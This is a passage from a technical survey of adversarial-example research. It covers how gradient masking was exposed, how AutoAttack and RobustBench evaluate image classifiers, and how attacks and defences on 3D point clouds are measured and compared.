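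Other defences randomly changed the image or the network before each classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws. A few defences passed the image through a long internal loop, which made the gradient shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. In that case, the attacker rewrites the search in terms of a different variable so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

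With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The four tested on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the two tested on ImageNet kept 0%. The partly broken defence, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, kept 47%.

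The same paper lists symptoms of a hidden gradient, all of them results that a properly working attack could not produce. An attacker who knows the whole network can do everything that an outsider can, so black-box attacks should never beat white-box ones. Many small steps should beat one large step, and allowing a larger change to the picture should never make the attack less successful. An attacker with no limit on that change should succeed every time, since they can replace the picture with a different one. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.

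Despite these checks, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the designers had tried to attack their own work adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them.

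### AutoAttack, one attack at a time

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate a defence poorly. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. To automate as much of the evaluation as they could, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings.

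The first attack is Auto-PGD, or APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and its success depends heavily on that choice. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It then checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. The attack therefore explores the whole permitted range early in the run before refining its most promising result.

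This first attack is designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and its gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1. A network computes p from raw scores, one per class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes p but none of the network's answers. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 2 while the other scores 0, p is 0.88. If the scores are 200 and 0, p differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away. The gradient is then exactly zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same PGD attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

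For the second attack, they designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −2/3 for scores of 2, 0 and −1, with the correct class first, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, in which APGD pushes the image towards nine wrong classes, one at a time. Those are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 in ImageNet.

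Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size did. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained to withstand L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD, which adapts its step size, reduced it to 54.00%. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It is mainly useful as a safeguard, because hiding the gradient does not stop it.

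AutoAttack runs the four attacks in this order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image that none of them breaks has been through 1,900 steps of the three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 random queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers now often treat it as more than a minimum. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

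### Which defences RobustBench accepts

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack, and they exclude defences that it cannot test reliably. A classifier must have gradients that are generally nonzero, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the three tricks that Athalye and colleagues had found in 2018. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they accepted this so that they could test the remaining defences reliably. A randomised defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it fails.

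Entrants must also have a public paper and hand over the trained network so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers may list a network they have not received, but only temporarily and labelled "unverified".

Some defences still receive scores that are too high, so the software raises a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues added this check because of a network that keeps only its strongest internal signals and sets the rest to zero. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack found 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

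All of these scores are upper bounds. For one CIFAR-10 entry, RobustBench also lists a lower bound, because the network's designers can prove that it classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly under any attack within the budget. It classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies within a 0.4-point range. The guarantee comes with low accuracy, since the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The best-scoring networks have no such proof, and the only evidence for their scores is that nobody has published a better attack.

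### A cube and a ball

CIFAR-10 has one leaderboard for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and another for an L2 budget of 0.5. Shifting all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget. An attacker on the L2 leaderboard can shift at most 254 values by 8/255, or all of them by about 2.3/255.

The L∞ budget is a cube centred on the original image, and the L2 budget is a ball with the same centre. The cube's corners are 1.74 from the centre, far outside the ball. The centres of its faces are only 0.031 away, so the ball extends beyond the cube in directions where a few pixel values change a lot. Because neither shape contains the other, a network can withstand every attack within one and still fail against an attack within the other.

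*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models from RobustBench, reports a mean robust accuracy of 76.36% on the L2 track and 53.44% on the L∞ track. The two tracks list different networks, but the smaller L2 perturbation budget probably explains most of the difference in accuracy.

The size of the budget has just as strong an effect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one network design with PGD adversarial training scores 46.95% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. The field uses 8/255 by convention, not because it marks a threshold in robustness.

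### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended classifiers and one undefended one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top score, 73.71%, came from a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. The table shows some of the main steps, along with an entry from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a component to Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

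| Classifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and extra photographs, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
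| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy under their own 20-step PGD attack, and no later attack on the published network has lowered that by as much as two points. Defences that relied on hidden gradients typically lost nearly all their accuracy once someone attacked them competently.

The improvement since 2018 has come largely from more data and larger networks, and the training method is still a variant of Mądry and colleagues'. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million pictures from an image generator, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. The gains are also getting smaller, with the best score in the table rising by about 15 points between 2018 and 2019 but by only 8 between 2020 and 2024. A lead of a few tenths of a point means little, because a score near 74% on 10,000 images has a standard error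 of about 0.4 points.

CIFAR-100 is much harder. The best entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. Its robust accuracy was 42.67% under AutoAttack alone, but a different attack, MALT, found one more adversarial example among the 10,000 test images.

Some published scores are higher than those on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Juntao Wu, Ziyu Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 95.76%, is higher than that of the undefended network in the table. This result is fairly convincing because the network has an ordinary design and nothing in it obviously interferes with gradients.

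Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports an even higher figure, 76.4%, for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a new final layer. This figure needs more caution because Wang tested on only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and, as Wang acknowledges, the new layer hides gradients. The layer also compares each image with averages over the group of images classified at the same time, so the result for one image can depend on the others in its group. Wang designed an attack for this layer that uses simpler copies of the network to find adversarial examples, but outside researchers have not yet had much time to look for a stronger attack.

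### How MeanSparse lost its record

MeanSparse shows why RobustBench has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. A network passes an image through many layers, each of which turns it into a set of internal signals called features. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations of a feature around its average value carry little information about the picture but give an attacker room to work. They therefore took a network that had already gone through adversarial training and inserted the following operation before each activation function (the simple non-linear step that follows each layer):

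output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, otherwise a

Here, a is the feature's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the training images, and α sets the width of the blocked zone. If a feature has a mean of 5 and the blocked zone extends 1 either side, values of 4.2 and 5.9 both become 5, while a value of 6.3 stays at 6.3.

The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, compared with 73.71% for the same network without the operation. But the operation's output is constant inside the blocked zone, so the gradient there is zero. This hinders attackers who follow gradients. Amini and colleagues said they added the operation only after training because the zero gradient would have made training through it impossible.

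RobustBench's entry for MeanSparse reports a second test using APGD with BPDA, which replaces the flat zone with a smooth function when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10% in this test, about 0.6 points below that of the unmodified network. The same thing happened on the two other networks for which the leaderboards show both figures.

| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Score without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
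|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, the leading network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

On this evidence, MeanSparse made AutoAttack less effective without making any of the three networks more robust. RobustBench ranks entries by the best known robust accuracy, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues are first. Papers that copy the AutoAttack column get a different winner. Bunzel's survey, published in July 2026, still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

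### What a score of 100% would mean

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that nobody can close the whole 26-point gap between 73.71% and a perfect score, more because of the test than because of the networks.

They first trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Assuming perfect synthetic images, the accuracy calculated from the loss levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the networks they are based on, which score in the low seventies at best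 and belong to a single family of designs.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the pictures to find out what the remaining 10% consisted of. Their best network had failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4, a vision-language model (a network that takes both pictures and text), each labelled all 2,629 and marked each answer as low or high confidence. The people got about 64% right on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right, since the network had, and estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%.

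This estimate is generous because it assumes people would get all 7,371 of those images right. If they got only 95% right, the total would be 87%. All three participants also belonged to the research team. The comparison favours people in another way, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, because AutoAttack had designed the changes to fool the network and nobody had tried to fool the participants. The 90.46% is suggestively close to the limit in the formula, but both numbers are too rough for the match to prove much.

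Sorting the images individually gives better evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this lenient rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In some of the invalid images, nobody could make out a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the altered picture now looked like, for example, a bird instead of a deer.

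These 727 images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because a person would no longer give them their original labels. To score 100%, a network would have to give them those labels anyway. RobustBench chose its budgets on the assumption that changes within them preserve the true label, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this seems to be false for about 7% of the test images. Without the invalid images, the leading network scores 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

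Researchers can't just delete the 727 images from the test set, because AutoAttack produces different pictures for each network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Changes that look like faint noise are enough to fool an undefended network, but a robust network is often fooled only when the picture starts to resemble something else. The share of invalid images may therefore grow as networks improve, so people would have to check the attacked images again for each new top-scoring network.

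GPT-4's result in this study is the closest these leaderboards come to testing a vision-language classifier. It classified 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, which would give 85.31% overall on the same generous assumption. This measures how well it handles images designed to fool a different network, and nobody attacked GPT-4 directly. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Neither of RobustBench's two CIFAR leaderboards for L∞ attacks lists a vision-language model. AutoAttack could not run in full on models available only as an online service, because three of its four attacks need gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text. It adds that adversarial training scales poorly with model size.

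### The cost on ordinary images

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do, but papers rarely show how many more, because they compare new robust networks with older robust ones. To measure the difference, Bunzel took each of the 186 robust models in *VanillaBench* and looked up the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design, or a similar design if nobody had published a figure for that one.

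| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to ordinary networks | Gap, exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 models) |

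These figures come from the tables in *VanillaBench*, which contradict some of the paper's captions. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean clean accuracy of these models is 87.49%.

The 17.47 points for CIFAR-100 also look too high. Bunzel gives a gap of 20.21 points for the MeanSparse network, whose clean accuracy is 75.13%, so the ordinary network used for comparison must have scored 95.34%. Bunzel uses the same figure for this stand-in network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, 95.34% would be close to the best result ever listed, 96.08%, and Bunzel gives only 80.75% for another network of the same family. Some CIFAR-10 accuracies were probably used in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake. The 13.96 points from exact matches are more reliable, though they come from only ten models.

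The averages also mix old models with new ones. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, 1.1 points below that of the undefended network on the same leaderboard, but the top-ranked model is much larger and was trained on far more images. An undefended network of that size, trained on as many images, would presumably be more accurate than the one listed, so adversarial training probably lowers clean accuracy by more than 1.1 points.

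Some researchers combine clean and robust accuracy into one figure. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the mean of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lists one method with 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, a mean of 65.60%. Another has 81.90% and 49.40%, a mean of 65.65%, so it ranks slightly higher despite being less robust. Bunzel does not combine the two because such differences are lost in any single number.

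A mean with equal weights also describes most uses poorly, because it treats half of all inputs as under attack. Suppose instead that attackers alter a share q of the inputs, always with full knowledge of the network, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The undefended CIFAR-10 network then gets 94.78% × (1 − q) of the inputs right, because it fails on every attacked one. Mądry and colleagues' network gets 87.14% × (1 − q) + 44.04% × q, which is higher only if q is above about 15%. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the threshold is about 1.5%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is still about 11% for the leading network when it is compared with an ordinary one that scores 80.75%.

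## How attacks on point clouds are measured and reported

The image leaderboards can compare classifiers because every classifier faces the same budget and the same attacks. Researchers who attack point clouds haven't agreed on a standard budget or set of attacks. One reason is that an attacker can add or remove points, and the L2 and L∞ budgets make sense only when the number of points stays the same.

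### Shifting, adding and removing points

Shifting points is the point cloud attack most similar to attacking an image. FGSM and PGD work the same way as on images, except that they change coordinates instead of pixel values. Most published attacks on point clouds are of this type.

Adding points is harder to set up because a new point can go anywhere in space, so the search has no obvious place to begin. Xiang and colleagues placed new points at the positions of critical points (the ones that supply PointNet's maxima) and let a gradient-based search move them. New points that ended up more than 0.01 from the object counted as added. The rest barely changed the shape and could be discarded. They also tried adding up to three compact clusters of 32 points, or up to three miniature airplanes of 64 points, to imitate small drones hovering around the object.

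An attacker who removes points has to find the ones the classifier relies on most. *Adaptive Local Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Clouds for Augmented Reality* (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2023) describes a method that treats removing a point as moving it to the centre of the cloud, so that a gradient can estimate the effect. Choosing the points well makes a large difference. PointNet tolerates the random loss of half its points, but in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023), removing 200 chosen points out of 1,024 lowered its accuracy from 87.64% to 59.64%, even though the points were chosen using a separately trained PointNet.

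The L2 distance between an original cloud S and an altered cloud S′ is

D(S, S′) = √( Σᵢ |s′ᵢ − sᵢ|² )

where |s′ᵢ − sᵢ| is the distance that point number i has moved. The formula pairs points by their number in the list, so an added point has no partner. An L∞ budget fails for the same reason, since it limits how far existing coordinates may move but not where a new point may appear. Pairing points by number is also fragile because the order of the list means nothing. If two points that are 1 apart swap places in the list, the shape is unchanged but the L2 distance is 1.4.

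### One stray point or a thousand small shifts

Xiang and colleagues therefore ignored the numbering and measured how far each point of the altered cloud is from the nearest point of the original:

Hausdorff: D(S, S′) = max over y in S′ of ( min over x in S of |y − x|² )

Chamfer: D(S, S′) = (1/|S′|) · Σ over y in S′ of ( min over x in S of |y − x|² )

Here |S′| is the number of points in the altered cloud. Both formulas square the distances. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of the squared values, and the Chamfer distance is their average.

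If an attacker adds one point to a cloud of 1,024, at a distance of 0.3 from the nearest original point, the Hausdorff measure is 0.3², or 0.09. The Chamfer measure is 0.09/1,025, or about 0.00009, because the other 1,024 points have not moved. If the attacker instead moves every point by 0.01, which is less than the usual gap between neighbours, each point is still nearest to its own original position, and both measures are 0.01², or 0.0001. The two attacks therefore have similar Chamfer values, but the Hausdorff value is 900 times larger for the added point.

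Neither conclusion is entirely right. A person would notice the stray point before the small shifts, and a program that deletes isolated points would remove it easily, while the small shifts are harder to undo.

The choice of measure also changes the attack, because the attack is optimized to keep the measure small. When Xiang and colleagues used Hausdorff distance, their attack added 88 points on average, and none was farther than 0.18 from the object. With Chamfer distance, it added only 51, but some were as far away as 0.42.

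Both formulas measure distances only from the altered cloud to the original, so they do not detect missing points. An attacker could delete 1,000 of the 1,024 points and both distances would be zero. Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding the removal of points. Ji and colleagues also use a one-way Chamfer measure, although their benchmark includes an attack that removes points.

Other researchers use the same names for different formulas. Liu and colleagues measure in both directions and keep the larger result, and they square the distances for Chamfer but not for Hausdorff. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) adds the two directions together in its Chamfer term and does not square the distances. The table applies these definitions to the two attacks above.

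| Measure | One added point, 0.3 away | Every point moved by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | undefined | 0.32 |
| Hausdorff, Xiang and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Hausdorff, Liu and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Chamfer, Xiang and colleagues | 0.00009 | 0.0001 |
| Chamfer, Nampoothiry and colleagues | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The two attacks are nearly tied on one Chamfer measure and differ by a factor of almost 70 on the other.

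### 100% success on 250 shapes

Xiang and colleagues took 25 random test shapes from each of the ten largest classes in ModelNet40: airplane, bed, bookshelf, bottle, chair, monitor, sofa, table, toilet and vase. They tried to make PointNet mistake each of these 250 shapes for each of the other nine classes, which gives 2,250 victim-target pairs.

For each pair, the search had no fixed budget and minimised

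f(S′) + λ · D(S, S′)

The term f is the amount by which the target class's score falls short of the highest other score, and it is zero once the target class scores highest. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors staying close to the original. The attack adjusted λ over ten rounds and kept the smallest successful change.

| Attack | Average success | Success on the hardest class pair | Average size of the change |
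|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 100% | 100% | L2 0.3032 |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 100% | 100% | 0.0105 |
| Added points, Chamfer | 100% | 100% | 0.00027 |
| One added cluster | 78.8% | 4% | cluster 0.54 wide |
| Three added clusters | 99.3% | 80% | clusters 0.18 wide |
| One added airplane | 54.6% | 8% | airplane altered by L2 0.55 |
| Three added airplanes | 97.3% | 56% | airplanes altered by L2 0.02 |

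Each class pair has only 25 shapes, so 4% means that the attack worked on one of them.

If an L2 distance of 0.3032 were spread evenly over 1,024 points, each would move by about 0.009, in an object that fits in a ball of radius 1. The attack moved about 80% of the points by less than 0.005, and most of the others by no more than 0.03. This change is small by any of the measures above, but it was enough to produce any of nine chosen wrong answers.

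The shifted clouds rarely fooled other networks. Success rates ranged from 1.9% (on DGCNN) to 5.5%, even though any wrong answer now counted as a success. Xiang and colleagues suggested that 3D networks might have special properties that prevent transfer. Their results for added clusters point to a simpler explanation. Three clusters fooled a PointNet with different starting weights 48.3% of the time and DGCNN 16.9% of the time. The search for shifted points stops pushing toward the target class once that class is ahead, then makes the change as small as possible. The result only just fools the network it was made for, which would explain why slightly different networks usually classify it correctly.

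The 1.9% also shows that these shapes are unusually easy to classify. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, DGCNN misclassifies 10.6% of the ModelNet40 test shapes before any attack. Either the ten largest classes are much easier for networks to classify than the other thirty, or Xiang and colleagues left out shapes that DGCNN already got wrong.

More recent papers don't appear to use this set. Nampoothiry and colleagues describe the full ModelNet40 test set and mention no smaller selection, as do Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *APC*. Both papers also count any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. A success rate near 100% in these papers therefore covers more varied shapes than Xiang and colleagues' result, but an easier attack.

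### Success at any distance, accuracy at a fixed one

An attack that searches for the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification produces a distance for each shape, while an attack with a fixed budget produces the share of shapes still classified correctly. Readers could calculate that share from the individual distances by counting how many exceed the budget, but papers usually publish only the average distance. If every shape in a test set needs an L2 change of 0.3, accuracy at a budget of 0.2 is 100%. If half the shapes need 0.1 and half need 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but accuracy at a budget of 0.2 is 50%.

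Most later papers do set a limit in advance, but the limits vary widely. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) mainly let each coordinate change by up to 0.05 in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used limits of 0.18 and 0.45 in *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, as did *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*. In *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set the limit to 0.32 for the standard attacks they used for comparison.

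| Source | Limit on shifting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | none | success rate and average distance |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.05 per coordinate | accuracy |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.16 per coordinate | accuracy |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.18 or 0.45 per coordinate | success rate, initially correct shapes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.32 for the standard attacks | success rate, all shapes |
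| Nampoothiry and colleagues | 0.55 per point | success rate |

On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range of a pixel value. Point coordinates usually run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 is 2.5% of their range and a budget of 0.45 is 22.5%. With a budget of 0.45, an attacker could flatten any object less than 0.9 thick into a sheet, or move the legs of a chair halfway to its middle. Attacks seldom make such drastic changes because they also try to keep the change small by other means. But a budget of 0.45 does not by itself ensure that a person would still recognise the shape, and an altered cloud that a person would not recognise is not an adversarial example.

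Papers also differ in the scale and number of points. Xiang and colleagues fitted 1,024 points into a ball of radius 1, while Zhao and colleagues used 2,048 points in a unit cube. Moving every point by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 0.32 with 1,024 points and 0.45 with 2,048. Zhao and colleagues use Xiang and colleagues' formulas for Chamfer and Hausdorff distance but print the values multiplied by 100. The Chamfer distance they print as 1.7 for their own attack is therefore 0.017, about 60 times the average that Xiang and colleagues reported for added points.

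*Less Is More* (2025) reports six distance measures for each attack, several scaled by their own powers of ten, along with the number of points moved. This at least lets readers choose the measure they care about. The results also show that an attack can keep the distance small while moving nearly all of an object's points. GeoA3, an older attack in the comparison, has a Chamfer distance below 0.0005 on ModelNet40 but moves 957 points.

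Papers on point clouds calculate success rates in the same two ways that cause trouble for images. Tang and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of shapes that the network classified correctly before the attack, while Zhao and colleagues divide by the total number of shapes.

Ji and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.49% for Perturb, Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack. The attack was computed on one PointNet and tried on eight networks with and without defences. Those networks already misclassify about 12% of unaltered shapes on average, so the attack added almost no errors, although the same method succeeds every time against the network it targets.

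Part of the apparent progress in transfer also comes from larger budgets. Tang and colleagues compared their attack with Xiang and colleagues' on ModelNet10, the ten-class version of ModelNet40. Tang and colleagues' attack describes a shape by 128 spheres that fill its interior, changes the spheres, and rebuilds the surface around them. At a budget of 0.18, the clouds it made to fool PointNet also fooled DGCNN 24.78% of the time, and at 0.45 the rate was 49.56%. Xiang and colleagues' attack stayed at about 1.4% at both budgets, because it searches for the smallest change and so doesn't use the larger budget. Tang and colleagues' attack clearly transfers better, but half of its success at 0.45 comes from the larger budget.

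### Topo-ADV

Near-perfect success rates are now so common that new attacks have to stand out in other ways. Nampoothiry and colleagues compared their attack, Topo-ADV, with ten earlier ones on ModelNet40. Against an undefended PointNet, all eleven succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, and four reached 100%. Topo-ADV reached 99.86% on PointNet and 100% on DGCNN.

Topo-ADV is designed to change a shape's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and hollows. One can find these features in a point cloud by growing a ball around every point. As the balls grow, they merge into larger pieces, form loops and enclose hollows, and eventually fill in the loops and hollows. Persistent homology records the ball size at which each feature appears and disappears. The attack uses gradients to change this record and push the classifier towards a wrong answer, while aiming to preserve the surface. Points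 can slide along the surface but not leave it. The attack takes up to 300 steps and restarts from a different starting point if it fails. Each cloud takes about eight seconds on a laptop.

Whether Topo-ADV is less visible than earlier attacks depends on which of the two measures in the main comparison is used. Topo-ADV does better on how evenly the points are spaced, scoring 0.0121 on PointNet against 0.2883 for the next best attack, HiT-ADV (lower is better). HiT-ADV does better on changes in curvature, by a factor of 2.6 on PointNet and nearly 15 on DGCNN.

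Nampoothiry and colleagues also report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024, against 0.32 for a recent attack called CFG. This comparison is doubtful because the figures for CFG, which include an L2 distance of 0.22 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.36, can't all be in the same units. If the L2 distance over all the points is 0.22, no single point can be 0.36 from where it started. Sliding points along the surface also keeps the Chamfer distance low almost automatically, since a point that leaves its old position moves closer to another original point. On L2, which measures how far each point moved, Topo-ADV's change is more than twice as large as CFG's.

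The evidence that topology makes the attack work is weak. When Nampoothiry and colleagues kept only the part of the attack that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, it still succeeded 99.19% of the time. Adding the topological part lowered this to 99.09%, and adding the part that preserves the surface raised it to 99.86%. The attack changes the record of hollows far more than the records of pieces or loops. Other attacks might change the record of hollows just as much, but Nampoothiry and colleagues do not report this measurement for them.

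They also conclude that the attack works under small budgets, but the smallest budget they tried was 0.55, more than a quarter of the width of the ball that usually holds the object. Raising the budget to 1.0 increased success by only 0.09 points, so the budget was hardly limiting the attack. An experiment at 0.05 would have been more informative than one at 1.0.

### Breaking the defences

Early results suggested that point clouds might be easier to protect than images. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) found that simple defences worked against white-box attacks. A natural defence is to delete points that lie far from their neighbours, since many attacks create such points.

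DUP-Net, published in 2019, extends this idea. It computes each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that distance is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. A network then adds points to fill in the surface, and PointNet classifies the result. Sun and colleagues attacked DUP-Net in stages, each time using more knowledge of the defence.

| What the attack took into account | Accuracy of PointNet alone | Accuracy with DUP-Net | Average L2 change |
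|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the filling-in network | 2.3% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| The whole defence | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The first two attacks failed because deleting points has no useful gradient. Sun and colleagues solved this with a method similar to the one Athalye and colleagues had used for images. At each step, they noted which points the defence would delete, treated that choice as fixed, and computed the gradient through the remaining points. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time, but it needed about twice the L2 distance. The success rate alone therefore does not show that DUP-Net forced the attack to make larger changes to the point cloud.

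DUP-Net did not help against PGD. With a limit of just 0.01 per coordinate, PGD cut accuracy to 7.1% without DUP-Net and 5.4% with it. Sun and colleagues explain that the network DUP-Net uses to fill in points is itself sensitive to many tiny shifts.

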